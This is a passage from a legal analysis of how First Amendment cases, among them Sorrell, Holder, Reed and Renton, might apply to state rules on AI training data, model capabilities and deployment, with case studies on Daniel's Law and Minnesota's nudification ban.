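Lower courts have cited *Sorrell* in at least 590 cases, and the result often depends on which passage they use. Federal trial courts in Massachusetts and Hawaii quoted the sentence allowing incidental burdens on speech in 2020 and 2021 cases about Covid rules on evictions and masks. But the Second Circuit relied heavily on *Sorrell* in 2012 when it threw out the conviction of a salesman who promoted a drug for an unapproved use. The Fourth Circuit cited the sentence about creating and disseminating information in 2023, when it held that the First Amendment may protect livestreaming a traffic stop.

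The hardest recent cases concern home addresses. In 2020, a gunman killed Daniel Anderl, a federal judge's son, at the family's home in New Jersey. The state responded with Daniel's Law, which lets judges, police officers and certain other officials demand that businesses stop disclosing the officials' home addresses and phone numbers. Atlas, a company with about 19,000 subscribers, has sued many data brokers for ignoring such demands. The brokers argue that the law is content-based.

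EPIC's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform LLC* (2025), a brief by a privacy advocacy group, argues that *Sorrell* requires First Amendment scrutiny only for information restrictions that discriminate by viewpoint. Viewpoint discrimination did make Vermont's law especially vulnerable, but the brief reads the opinion too narrowly, because Kennedy wrote that a content- and speaker-based burden was enough to trigger scrutiny. The New Jersey Attorney General's *Atlas Data Privacy v. We Inform* (2025) makes a safer argument that privacy laws have long existed alongside the First Amendment, that the law at issue is content-neutral, and that it mostly affects commercial speech.

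On October 27, 2026, the Fourth Circuit rejected a similar defence and struck down West Virginia's version of the law. Smalley (2026), in *Court strikes down West Virginia law*, reports that the judges considered the law content-based and thought it made data brokers liable in too many circumstances. For example, an official could sue without first asking the business to stop. The court said the statute differed notably from those in more than a dozen other states, so some of those may survive.

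New Jersey gives businesses ten days to comply with a request, which should help the law's defense. But the state's supreme court has held that officials can win damages without proving the business's state of mind. First Amendment experts quoted in Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* think this ruling has probably doomed the law, because the Third Circuit had hinted that such a reading could make it unconstitutional. The Third Circuit was still considering the challenge when it refused to pause the lawsuits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*.

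Courts may also protect a company that wants to keep data to itself. New York City required DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber Eats to give restaurants their customers' names, contact details and orders. *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps' data unconstitutional* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on August 5, 2026, the Second Circuit unanimously held that this was unconstitutional compelled speech, because the apps had to disclose information about their customers and not just about their own services. This data is at least as mundane as the prescription records in *Sorrell*. A state that made AI developers give their users' conversations to other companies could face the same objection.

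### Virology papers and datasets for sale

Suppose a state forbids developers to train models on papers that explain how to make viruses more contagious. Anyone may still read, print or sell the papers. Officials would have to check what a paper is about to apply the rule, even if the state says it regulates only computation. The state also cares about the paper mainly because of what the model might later tell someone. If a model's answers are protected speech, withholding the papers from its training looks a lot like withholding prescription records from a drug company's sales representative.

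The state has a better reason than Vermont had, because it fears that a murderer will get help with a crime, while Vermont feared that doctors would be persuaded to make a lawful choice. Kennedy's rule against restricting speech because it might persuade people had an exception for "circumstances far from those presented here", which surely covers a man-made pandemic. This difference might help the state's rule survive strict scrutiny, but it doesn't make it a rule about conduct.

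Narrow tailoring would be harder to prove. The papers would still be in libraries and online, and a model that can search the web could find them when a user asks. The state would need evidence, perhaps from comparing models trained with and without the papers, that leaving them out makes a model much less useful to an attacker. It would also have to explain why it couldn't rely on filters that stop the finished model from answering dangerous questions. If the state excluded all of biology to be safe, models would also become worse at medicine, and a court would probably hold that the rule burdened far more speech than necessary.

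A state might let a private laboratory sell its measurements of how thousands of mutations affect a virus to universities and drug companies, but not to AI developers. Such a ban would resemble Vermont's law, because the state would be deciding which customers may have a private company's information. The state's best defence is that it chose AI developers because a model could pass the results on to millions of people, not because of any opinion the developers hold. The TikTok case shows that a special characteristic like this can justify singling out a company, although a court would still apply at least intermediate scrutiny. The defence would be much weaker if the legislature also complained in its findings that chatbots mislead people about vaccines.

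The state could instead restrict the measurements to vetted laboratories, whatever the laboratories' purpose. Kennedy's opinion suggests that a court would view this more favourably. West Virginia's defeat shows that it still might not be enough, because a ban on disclosing measurements of viruses singles out a subject, as a ban on disclosing addresses does. New Jersey's new data broker law, which bans sales of sensitive data, may soon test how far a state can go with personal data. However, Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law* reports that regulators enforcing the ban will take into account complaints that the law is unclear.

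A government has the most freedom to restrict access to data it holds itself. In *Los Angeles Police Department v. United Reporting* (1999), the Supreme Court described a limit on who could obtain arrested people's addresses as only a refusal to share the government's own information. A public health agency could therefore probably withhold its virus measurements from everyone. It is less certain that the agency could give them to newspapers but not to AI developers, because Kennedy noted in *Sorrell* that eight justices in the 1999 case had recognised that selective access can burden speech.

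### Whether weights are information

Kennedy's sentence covers the creation of information as well as its dissemination. If model weights are information in his sense, a developer could argue that both publishing them and running the training that creates them are speech. That would undermine the first premise of the conduct argument for nearly every rule on training.

The legal scholar Jane Bambauer gives the fullest academic defence of treating data as speech. *Is Data Speech?* (Bambauer, 2014) argues that privacy laws wrongly assume that collecting data isn't speech, and that scholars have failed to find a meaningful difference between data and more traditional expression. According to Tushnet's notes on a talk about an early draft (*Santa Clara Internet Law WIP part 4*, 2013), Bambauer defined information as an objective representation of something that happened, and data as information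 that someone intentionally recorded, such as handwritten notes, photographs or server logs. She proposed that the First Amendment applies whenever the government purposely stops people from knowing something.

Weights don't fit her definition well. A photograph records a particular scene, but no single weight in a language model represents anything that happened. A developer could reply that statistics are information even though they summarise many events. If an economist calculates from survey data that an extra year of school raises wages by 8%, she can plainly publish that number, and weights are also numbers that a computer calculated from data. But a reader learns something about wages from the economist's number, and almost nothing from a weight until a machine uses it with billions of others. Tushnet's notes raise a similar question about how server logs can be speech if nobody has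 examined them.

Bambauer's critics would reject her argument at an earlier step. Richards (2005), in *Reconciling Data Privacy and the First Amendment*, had already argued that in many commercial settings courts have never applied heightened scrutiny to restrictions on speech, so not every rule about the flow of information regulates speech. *Sorrell* weakens that argument without refuting it, because many of the rules Breyer listed are still in force. Tushnet's *Free Expression Scholars Conference part 3* (2013) records a discussion of Bambauer's draft, led by the law professor Frank Pasquale, that raised securities and antitrust law. According to the notes, Bambauer's theory can accommodate antitrust law because that law forbids the collusion rather than the words.

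In *What Happens if Data Is Speech* (2013), Josh Blackman, one of the lawyers behind the *Defense Distributed* petition, proposes that an algorithm's output should get more protection the more a person interacts with it, and less if the algorithm works largely on its own. He was writing about outputs, but if courts applied the same idea to weights, a frontier model's weights would get little protection, since nobody chooses their values.

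Taken literally, Kennedy's sentence would protect far too much. A laboratory that infects ferrets with a modified flu virus is creating information, yet a state can surely require it to have sealed rooms and trained staff. Bambauer's test explains why, since the state is trying to stop the virus from escaping, not to stop scientists from learning. The same test would distinguish a licence that depends on whether thieves could steal a model's weights from a ban on training models that can explain virology. Only the ban is meant to keep people from knowing something, so a developer could challenge it under *Sorrell* even if the weights themselves aren't expressive.

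## Rules triggered by what a model can do

A capability trigger is a legal duty that applies because of what a model can do. Applying one usually means examining what the model produces, which a compute threshold doesn't require. Similarly, a state could license every printing press heavier than ten tonnes without looking at a printed page, but it would have to examine what each press produced if it licensed only those that could print convincing banknotes. Capability triggers therefore make it harder to defend premise 3 of the conduct argument, that the reason for a rule is unrelated to what anyone expresses. How much harder depends on the capability, since breaking into a hospital's network has little in common with changing how people vote.

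### How SB 53 and the June 2026 order describe dangerous models

SB 53 covers companies based on their compute and revenue, and capability matters only once a company is covered. A large developer must explain in its framework how it judges whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Such a risk can come from a model that gives "expert-level assistance" with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft "with no meaningful human oversight", or evades the control of its developer or user.

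A model can attack a network or escape control without a human audience, but expert-level assistance consists mostly of words that someone reads. The legislature evidently knew this, because it excluded risks from "information that a frontier model outputs" if people can already find much the same information elsewhere. Even the clause on autonomous crime covers some acts carried out through words, such as theft by false pretence, which a model could commit by persuading a bank clerk to send it money.

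Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which invites developers to let the government review models before release, has a narrower trigger. It concerns "covered frontier models", and HSF Kramer says officials are to develop benchmarks for identifying models that may pose heightened cybersecurity risks. By late June the government had published neither the benchmarks nor a definition of the term.

Cyber capability looks like the best candidate for a content-neutral trigger because breaking into a computer expresses nothing, but the term also covers finding and describing flaws. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found exploitable flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. An engineer who asks a model to describe such a flaw receives text, which she can use to repair the system or attack it. A benchmark that scores a model on explaining flaws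 is much closer to measuring speech than one that scores it only on breaking in.

### Four ways a capability leads to harm

The danger can reach its victims in four ways:

- the model acts directly, as when an agent breaks into a network;
- it produces a working artefact, such as malware;
- it gives a person dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for a weapon;
- it changes people's minds.

States have a strong legal basis for regulating models that act directly. As *Vartuli* suggests, an agent's commands to a server are not speech, and the damage they cause does not depend on what opinions the model would express. A trigger could cover any model "able to gain unauthorised access to a computer network without human help". Officials could apply it by checking whether the model got into a test network, without judging anything it wrote.

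Malware may need a person only to start it. *Corley*, the DVD decryption case, supports the state because the court upheld a ban aimed at what a program makes a computer do. Security researchers read malware to learn how to stop it, so a developer could argue that the code its model writes also informs people. The state can reduce that problem by asking only whether the code works, which testers can find out by running it on an isolated machine.

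A model's dangerous knowledge harms nobody until a person understands its answer and acts on it. The state can't describe a dangerous answer without describing its subject, however good the state's motive. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010).

### Expert advice to terrorist groups

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a group that the Secretary of State has designated as a foreign terrorist organisation. Besides money and weapons, support includes "training", which Congress defined as teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge, and "expert advice or assistance" based on specialised knowledge. At the time, offenders faced up to 15 years in prison.

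The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights group, wanted to support the lawful activities of two designated organisations, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) in Turkey and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. With its president and several other groups, it planned to teach PKK members how to settle disputes peacefully under international law and how to petition the United Nations. They sued before anyone had prosecuted them.

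The government argued that the law regulated conduct, the act of supporting terrorists, and burdened speech only incidentally, so the *O'Brien* test applied. Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed because whether the group could speak to the PKK depended on what it said. A lesson on petitioning the United Nations was illegal because it taught a specific skill, but a talk that conveyed only general knowledge was legal. Although the law might usually apply to conduct, the conduct here consisted of communicating a message.

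The Court still upheld the ban, six to three. Roberts applied a more demanding standard than *O'Brien*, without calling it strict scrutiny. He accepted the government's arguments that help with peaceful projects could free a group's resources for violence and make it look legitimate, and that the PKK might use negotiations to buy time after a setback. He deferred to Congress and the executive on these points because they concerned national security and foreign affairs. He also stressed that the law still let anyone praise the PKK or campaign for its cause, so long as they did not act under its direction or in coordination with it.

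Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought nobody had shown how lessons in international law free up resources the way money does. He would have read the law to cover this kind of teaching only if the speaker knew or intended that it would help the group's terrorism.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help but excludes publicly accessible information. The federal material-support law in *Holder* makes almost the same distinction, covering specialised skills but not general knowledge, and that distinction made the law content-based. If a state banned models that give expert-level help with weapons and copied California's exclusion for public information, the ban would be narrower and more sensible, but a developer could cite the exclusion as proof that the ban depends on content.

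The state might still win under the stricter standard. In *Holder*, the Court accepted an indirect link between law lessons and violence, and the link between a nerve agent recipe and a poisoning is much more direct. But the plaintiffs in *Holder* knew they were dealing with a designated terrorist group, while a chatbot answers millions of strangers, nearly all of them harmless. A state also has a weaker claim than Congress to deference on national security. A federal rule on weapons knowledge would therefore have better prospects than a state one, though *Holder* does not support treating either as a rule on conduct.

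### A manual for contract killers

On the night of March 3, 1993, James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse at Horn's home in Maryland. Horn's former husband had hired him, hoping to inherit the boy's injury settlement. Perry had prepared by reading *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers published by Paladin Press, and followed many of its instructions.

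The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. A trial judge ruled that the First Amendment protected the book, but the Fourth Circuit reinstated the suit in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). The court reasoned that people may advocate crime in the abstract, but a publisher has no right to supply detailed instructions with the purpose of helping readers commit murder. Paladin had agreed, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. The court thought a jury could also have inferred that intent from the book itself. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

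The ruling in *Rice* that the First Amendment didn't protect instructions for crime depended on the publisher's intent. The court accepted that the First Amendment might protect a publisher who merely foresaw that some reader would misuse a book, and a developer that trains its model to refuse weapons requests is much more like that publisher than like Paladin. A capability trigger applies whatever the developer intends. *Rice* therefore gives much less support to a rule covering every model with enough capability in chemistry than to the prosecution of someone who sold a chatbot made specifically for poisoners.

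### Models that change minds

A trigger based on persuasion would almost completely undermine premise 3. Suppose a state restricted any model that could shift voters' opinions by more than ten percentage points in a trial. Even without mentioning a topic or party, the rule would burden speech because listeners find it convincing, which was Vermont's mistake in *Sorrell*. Using a numerical threshold doesn't help, because the number still measures how words affect people's beliefs.

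A state could do more about deception. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court listed fraud and defamation among the few historic categories of speech that a state may restrict based on content without automatically facing strict scrutiny. A state could rely on the fraud category to defend a trigger limited to models that can trick people out of their savings. Its authority over political deception is less certain. Fortune (2026) reports that a court blocked California's law on election deepfakes on First Amendment grounds, but that Minnesota's had so far survived a challenge from one of Elon Musk's companies.

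### Rules defined by "function or purpose"

Regulators can object that this reasoning gives too much weight to content, because a capability is a function, not a message. The Supreme Court considered the limits of that distinction in two cases about signs.

Good News Community Church in Gilbert, Arizona, had no building of its own, so it put up signs telling people where to find its Sunday services. The town allowed political signs of up to 32 square feet and ideological signs of up to 20. Signs directing people to an event could be no bigger than six square feet, and the organisers had to take them down within an hour of its end. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), all nine justices agreed that these restrictions were unconstitutional. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a rule that is content-based on its face gets strict scrutiny even if the government's motive is innocent.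 He added that some content-based rules openly define speech by its subject, while subtler ones define it "by its function or purpose". The church's signs served to guide people to a service, and officials could recognise that function only by reading them.

In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a rule is not content-based merely because an official has to read a sign to apply it. Some judges had read *Reed* that way, which the Court called "too extreme". Austin let businesses put digital signs on their own premises but did not let billboard companies digitise signs that advertised things located elsewhere. An official had to read a billboard only to learn whether it concerned the place where it stood, and the rule treated an advertisement for a church the same as one for a car dealer. But the Court warned that a government may not replace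 an obvious distinction between subjects with a "function or purpose" proxy that has the same result.

The trigger "able to give expert help with a biological weapon" looks a lot like such a proxy. To apply it, a tester has to check whether the model's answer is about pathogens and whether it is correct. A trigger based on the ability to break into networks avoids this problem because the tester doesn't have to read anything addressed to a person.

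The state's broader argument is that *Reed* and *City of Austin* concern rules on speech. If weights are a machine part, a rule about their capabilities is no more content-based than a rule about a car's top speed. But this argument depends on premise 1, and it is most convincing for duties that don't affect the model's outputs, such as guarding the weights. If a rule stops people from receiving those outputs, the state must also address their rights as readers.

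### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

The first big test of these arguments involves a Minnesota law against software that turns ordinary photographs into realistic nudes. It passed in May 2026 with near-unanimous support. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) recounts how three women told legislators that a man they trusted had used such software to make pornographic images of them and dozens of others. Legislators also saw an estimate that one AI tool had produced three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The state's later press release identifies the tool as xAI's Grok.

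The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" images with it or doing so on their behalf. To nudify an image is to alter or generate it so that it shows an intimate part that was not in the original image of an identifiable person. The result must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" that the intimate part is that person's. The ban doesn't apply if the service requires technical skill, meaning that a human creator contributes substantial skill and judgment. The Attorney General can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the people depicted can sue.

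Fortune points out that most deepfake laws penalise the people who use the tools, not the companies that make them. HF 1606 instead applies to the company because of what its tool can produce. The state doesn't have to prove that the company knew about the image or that the person in it objected.

xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the law was content-based, covered far too much lawful expression and punished even companies that forbid nudification and try to stop it. It also argued that the state could rely on existing laws against spreading such images. Its examples include a satirical picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman, images made with the subject's consent, and images without any nudity. The last complaint arises because Minnesota's criminal code, from which the law takes its definition, counts the inner thigh as an intimate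 part. A realistic edit that puts a fully dressed man in swimming trunks might therefore be illegal. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) adds that the law could even cover people who edit photographs of themselves.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answered that the law regulates conduct, namely "whether a technical tool can have a certain feature", that users create the images, and that xAI has no speech of its own at stake. It relied on *Corley*, *Defense Distributed* and *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court compared selling tools that break digital locks to selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops. It cited *City of Austin* to show that a law can require officials to look at expression and still be content-neutral. It also pointed out that the law treats politicians and pop stars alike, and that a person who wants a nude photograph can still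 take one.

### Whether the picture is the function

The lock-pick comparison has a weakness, which is that nobody can tell whether an image editor has broken Minnesota's law without looking at the picture. The court in *Corley* never had to consider what any film showed, because DeCSS decrypted them all. In *Austin*, officials looked at a billboard only to see whether it referred to its location, but Minnesota's law depends on what the picture shows. Its realism requirement also depends on what a viewer would believe. The Supreme Court wrote in *Chiles* that "[t]he First Amendment is no word game", and on this view calling the function a feature changes little, because the function can't be separated from the picture's content.

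Minnesota's argument about privacy is stronger than its argument about features. The state says the victim's privacy is invaded when the tool makes the image, before anyone shares it. A law against hiding a camera in a changing room works similarly, because the wrong is complete when the camera records, even if the culprit never shows anyone the film. If a court accepted this argument, the state's interest would not depend on the image persuading or offending an audience. But a hidden camera captures something real, while a faked image injures its subject largely because it depicts her convincingly. Minnesota itself also describes the user who receives the image as its first audience. A court could well find the state's interest compelling and still treat the law as content-based.

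The exemption for skilled users supports the claim that the state objects to an easy tool rather than a kind of picture, since an artist may still make the same image by hand. But an image that took skill to make harms the woman in it just as much, so a court applying strict scrutiny would ask why the state didn't restrict those images too.

For many of the images, the state may not need the conduct argument. The First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity or sexual images of real children, and a law may ban tools for producing them, at least to some extent. The state's memorandum also calls images of adults made without consent "constitutionally unprotected", citing the Minnesota Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Casillas* (2020). Techdirt describes that case more accurately. The court accepted that the state's law on sharing intimate images punished protected speech, but upheld it under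 strict scrutiny because the legislature had drafted it narrowly. That law required proof that the person shared the image intentionally and without consent, and it had exceptions for purposes such as medicine and journalism. HF 1606 has none of these limits. The ACLU of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill but said the final one did not strike the right balance.

Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department filed a statement on August 18. The department argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

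### Four rulings and no answer yet

No court has decided whether HF 1606 regulates conduct or speech. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on July 31 and again on September 4. In the second ruling, he found that xAI's delay of nearly three months undermined its claim of irreparable harm, and that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He did not discuss who was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day. Frank then refused to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026).

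The Eighth Circuit suspended Minnesota's ban on "nudified" photos on October 2 (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The order was a single sentence and gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)). Judges normally consider a party's chance of winning before they grant such an order, so xAI has some reason for encouragement. But the judges may have been worried about strict liability or the size of the penalties, and may not have decided whether an image editor is a tool or a speaker.

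The appeal was still pending in early November. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, suggests that it may settle what state of mind a state must prove to hold an AI company liable. The Supreme Court relied on that ground in 1959, in the case of the Los Angeles bookseller who had not read his stock. If the Eighth Circuit did the same, it could leave open whether the law regulates a model's function rather than speech. Minnesota could then pass the law again with a knowledge requirement.

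### A trigger for testing and a trigger for holding back

HF 1606 forbids a capability outright. A legislature worried about pathogens could instead require developers to test their models for the relevant capability and let them decide whether to release the models. One might expect courts to review such a rule more leniently because it sounds much milder.

They wouldn't do so automatically. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court considered a law that made cable companies either fully scramble sexual channels or show them only late at night. Viewers could still watch, but the Court held that content-based burdens must pass the same scrutiny as content-based bans. Similarly, the church in Gilbert could put up signs, but only smaller ones and for a few hours.

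A testing duty is nonetheless safer. Nobody knows whether a model can help with a pathogen until someone has tested it, so that capability can't trigger the first test. The law has to use another trigger, such as compute, and every model above the threshold then takes the same tests. Some of the questions will be about viruses, but testing a model on virology doesn't stop anyone from discussing it. If the developer may release the model whatever the result, the duty doesn't keep any of the model's answers from readers.

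The difficulty begins when the law attaches consequences to a bad test result, such as six weeks of further tests by outside biologists before release. The delay would then depend on what information a model can provide, since a model that can provide a lot of information about virology would have to wait, while one that can provide none could go on sale. A developer could cite *Playboy* against such a rule, and the state would probably have to meet a demanding standard. But a six-week delay is much easier to justify than a ban, and the first tests would provide evidence that this particular model was dangerous.

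A duty to hold the model back until it is safe is even harder to defend if the danger is knowledge. The state could make the duty less severe by allowing release with a filter that blocks answers about weapons. Users could still use the model for everything else, so a filter burdens far less speech than keeping the model from the public. But by requiring one, the state would also dictate which answers the developer's chatbot may not give, more openly than under any other rule on these models. The state would lose what remains of its claim to regulate conduct, but it would have a better case on narrow tailoring. That would leave it better off, since a court would probably apply strict scrutiny to either version.

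The federal scheme for "covered frontier models" avoids these problems if it is voluntary, because a developer can then decline an invitation without losing anything. The export directive that followed ten days later led HSF Kramer to doubt whether the scheme is voluntary.

A duty to hold back a model would be easier to defend if it were triggered by hacking ability rather than weapons knowledge, because the developer would have to contain an agent's ability to attack computers, and the state's interest in preventing attacks doesn't depend on what anyone reads. A legislature worried about both should therefore put them in separate sections with separate findings, so that the section on hacking could stay in force if a court struck down the one on weapons knowledge.

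## Secondary effects as a justification for deployment rules

Under the secondary effects doctrine, a court may treat a rule that singles out one kind of speech as content-neutral, and so not apply strict scrutiny, if the rule targets something that accompanies the speech, such as nearby crime, rather than the speech's effect on its audience. The doctrine grew out of rules on where adult cinemas could open. A state whose AI deployment rule has to describe a model by what it produces could invoke the doctrine by saying that it is worried only about side effects. However, the doctrine excludes any harm that depends on how people react to what they read.

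### Adult cinemas in Renton

Renton, a city of about 32,000 people just south of Seattle, had no adult cinemas in 1980, when its mayor suggested regulating them. The council later banned cinemas specialising in sexual films from opening within 1,000 feet of a home, church, park or school. In early 1982 the ban's challengers bought two downtown cinemas in the prohibited area to show such films, and sued.

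In *Renton v. Playtime Theatres, Inc.* (1986), seven justices voted to uphold an ordinance that restricted where a cinema could operate based on the films it showed. Such a rule seems content-based, but Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the city could justify it without referring to what the films contained, because the city was mainly worried about crime, property values and the quality of its neighbourhoods. He reasoned that a city that disliked the films' message would have tried to close the cinemas or limit their number, not just restrict their location.

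The Court therefore applied a form of intermediate scrutiny, asking whether the ordinance served a substantial interest and left the cinemas reasonable alternatives. The cinemas could still use about 520 acres, more than 5% of Renton's land. The owners complained that almost none of the undeveloped part was for sale or rent, but Rehnquist answered that the First Amendment doesn't guarantee anyone a cheap site.

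Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the council had added its reasons only after the owners sued. Some of those reasons were plainly about the films, such as a finding that pornography degrades relationships between spouses. The ordinance also ignored adult bookshops and massage parlours. Brennan was probably right that some councillors objected to the films themselves, but the majority considered it enough that the council's "predominate" concerns were about secondary effects.

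### What a city has to prove

The city of Renton relied on Seattle's experience without doing its own study of the problem. The Court held that a city may do this if it reasonably believes the evidence is relevant to the problem it is addressing.

The justices stretched this standard furthest in *Erie v. Pap's A.M.* (2000). Erie, Pennsylvania, had banned public nudity, so dancers at a local club had to wear at least pasties and a G-string. Four justices combined *Renton* with the *O'Brien* test and called the ban a content-neutral rule on conduct, aimed at the crime and disease associated with such clubs. They let Erie rely on earlier cases and on its councillors' knowledge of the city. They conceded that requiring pasties and G-strings "may not greatly reduce" those problems.

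Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas also voted for the city, but they doubted that pasties would reduce crime. In their view, a general ban on nudity regulates conduct and needs no First Amendment review. Justice David Souter accepted the *O'Brien* test but wanted evidence. He admitted that he should have demanded it in a similar case nine years earlier, and attributed his mistake to ignorance.

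Two years later, in *City of Los Angeles v. Alameda Books, Inc.* (2002), the Court described the exchange of evidence more carefully. A Los Angeles study had found that between 1965 and 1975, robbery grew three times faster and prostitution 15 times faster in Hollywood, which had the most adult businesses, than in the city as a whole. The city required adult businesses to be at least 1,000 feet apart and later banned more than one in the same building. The ban applied to shops that both sold videos and had booths for watching them, although the study had not examined the effect of combining the two.

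The Court voted five to four to let the case continue. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four justices, set out three steps:

- the city offers evidence that fairly supports its reasoning, and "shoddy data or reasoning" won't do;
- the challenger can cast doubt on that reasoning, by attacking the evidence or producing evidence against it;
- if the challenger succeeds, the city must produce more.

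The city does not have to prove in advance that a new remedy will work, since nobody has tried it.

Justice Anthony Kennedy supplied the fifth vote but added a condition. A city must have reason to think that its rule will reduce the side effects while leaving the amount of speech about the same. In his example, two neighbouring adult shops together attract 100 customers a day. If the city separates them, each might attract 49, which may be too few to interest thieves. The city would then prevent a lot of crime while driving away only two customers. It could not tax the shops until half their customers stayed away, even if crime fell by half, because the tax would reduce crime only by reducing speech. O'Connor called this principle "unobjectionable" and thought existing law already contained it.

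### Signs outside embassies

The main limit on the doctrine comes from *Boos v. Barry* (1988). A District of Columbia law banned signs within 500 feet of a foreign embassy if they tended to bring its government into "public odium" or "public disrepute". One protester wanted to hold a sign reading "RELEASE SAKHAROV" outside the Soviet embassy. Officials cited *Renton* and said their real concern was a secondary effect, the country's duty under international law to protect diplomats' dignity.

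The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban on signs, and five justices agreed that listeners' reactions are not secondary effects. O'Connor wrote that the officials could have pointed to congestion, blocked entrances, visual clutter or the embassy's security, but they had relied only on the insult. She added that even Renton's ordinance would have been content-based if the city had wanted to protect the films' viewers from psychological damage. The Court upheld another clause of the same law, which, as lower courts had read it, let police disperse a group only when the group threatened an embassy's security or peace.

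The officials had tried to classify the harm from an insult as a secondary effect by pointing to a later consequence, the breach of a treaty. A state would make the same mistake if it argued that hospital admissions caused by chatbots' bad medical advice are a secondary effect.

The federal government invoked the secondary effects doctrine in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997) to defend the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime, with up to two years in prison, to send minors "indecent" material over the internet. The government called this "cyberzoning". The Court replied that the Act wasn't zoning because it covered all of cyberspace, and that its purpose was to protect children from the material itself, not from secondary effects. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), the Court had likewise refused to treat a city's ban on burning crosses and other hateful symbols as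 aimed only at secondary effects. *Reno* did not rule out a narrower online rule aimed at a real secondary effect.

### A label the justices distrust

Brennan warned in *Boos* that secondary effects "offer countless excuses" for suppressing political speech. A city could say that one party's rallies draw bigger crowds and so cause more congestion. In 2002 even Kennedy, whose vote Los Angeles needed, called the "content neutral" label a fiction. He thought these zoning rules were content-based but deserved intermediate scrutiny because cities have ordinary reasons to separate land uses, just as they have for slaughterhouses. Souter and two other dissenters proposed calling the rules "content correlated".

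The Court later held in *Reed* that a rule that is content-based on its face gets strict scrutiny even if the government's motive was innocent. That is hard to reconcile with Rehnquist's reasoning in *Renton*, although *Reed* did not overrule it. The easiest way to keep both rulings is to treat *Renton* as an exception for adult businesses, and Rehnquist did refer to "businesses that purvey sexually explicit materials". On that reading, a state that applied the doctrine to chatbots would be asking judges to widen an exception that several justices have found awkward.

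Hardly anyone seems to have used secondary effects to justify AI deployment rules. Thayer (2026), who defends age checks and other chatbot rules for the America First Policy Institute, relies mainly on the Texas age-check case, *Moody* and the TikTok case. The Texas law resembles zoning, since it keeps children out of part of the internet. But the Court upheld it because it burdens adults only incidentally, and lawyers defending online rules can now cite that reasoning instead of *Renton*.

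### Five harms from deployed models

A useful question in applying *Boos* to AI is whether the harm would still occur if nobody understood or believed the model's output. This question doesn't divide cases perfectly. Even the crime in Renton's theory depended partly on an audience's reaction, because customers visit an adult cinema for the films, although a thief who robs those customers isn't reacting to what they watched.

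Load on the power grid is the clearest secondary effect. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer AI video generation between 5 and 9 p.m. because video takes much more electricity than text. The grid would be just as strained if nobody watched the videos. Kennedy gave a similar example, the pollution from a newspaper's factory. His condition can be used to judge the rule. If people who used to make 100 videos an evening now make 98, mostly after nine, the peak falls with little loss of speech. If they make 50 and abandon the rest, the state has saved electricity mainly by reducing speech. Either way, the state may not need *Renton*, because the rule depends on the medium, not on what any video shows.

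Overwhelmed public agencies are harder to classify. Suppose a planning office receives 50,000 AI-written objections to a housing scheme. Reading them takes up staff time whether or not the staff find them convincing, so the harm resembles a crowd blocking an embassy's entrance. It would be different if the state complained that the objections mislead officials about how many residents care, because that harm occurs only if officials believe them.

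A restriction on models that draft objections would single out those models by the content of what they write, so this is a rare case in which *Renton* might help the state. But objections to a government plan are political speech, which courts value far more than sexual films. Brennan's warning also applies directly, because officials have an obvious motive to call their critics a nuisance. The office could instead limit how many objections each person files, or check that each comes from a real resident, without the state keeping a model from anyone.

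Automated fraud mostly works by deceiving people, as when a pensioner sends money because she believes the voice on the phone. The state should therefore rely on the rule that the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud, not on secondary effects. But some fraud deceives only machines. For example, an agent might open thousands of bank accounts with forged documents that software checks, and that harm is closer to the harm of a cyberattack.

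When an agent attacks a hospital's network, there is no listener. If the agent's commands are not speech, the damage isn't an effect of speech, and the secondary effects doctrine doesn't apply. The state could use the doctrine as a fallback if a court held that releasing the model is itself speech. It would then argue that the damage to the hospital's computers is unrelated to what the model tells its users.

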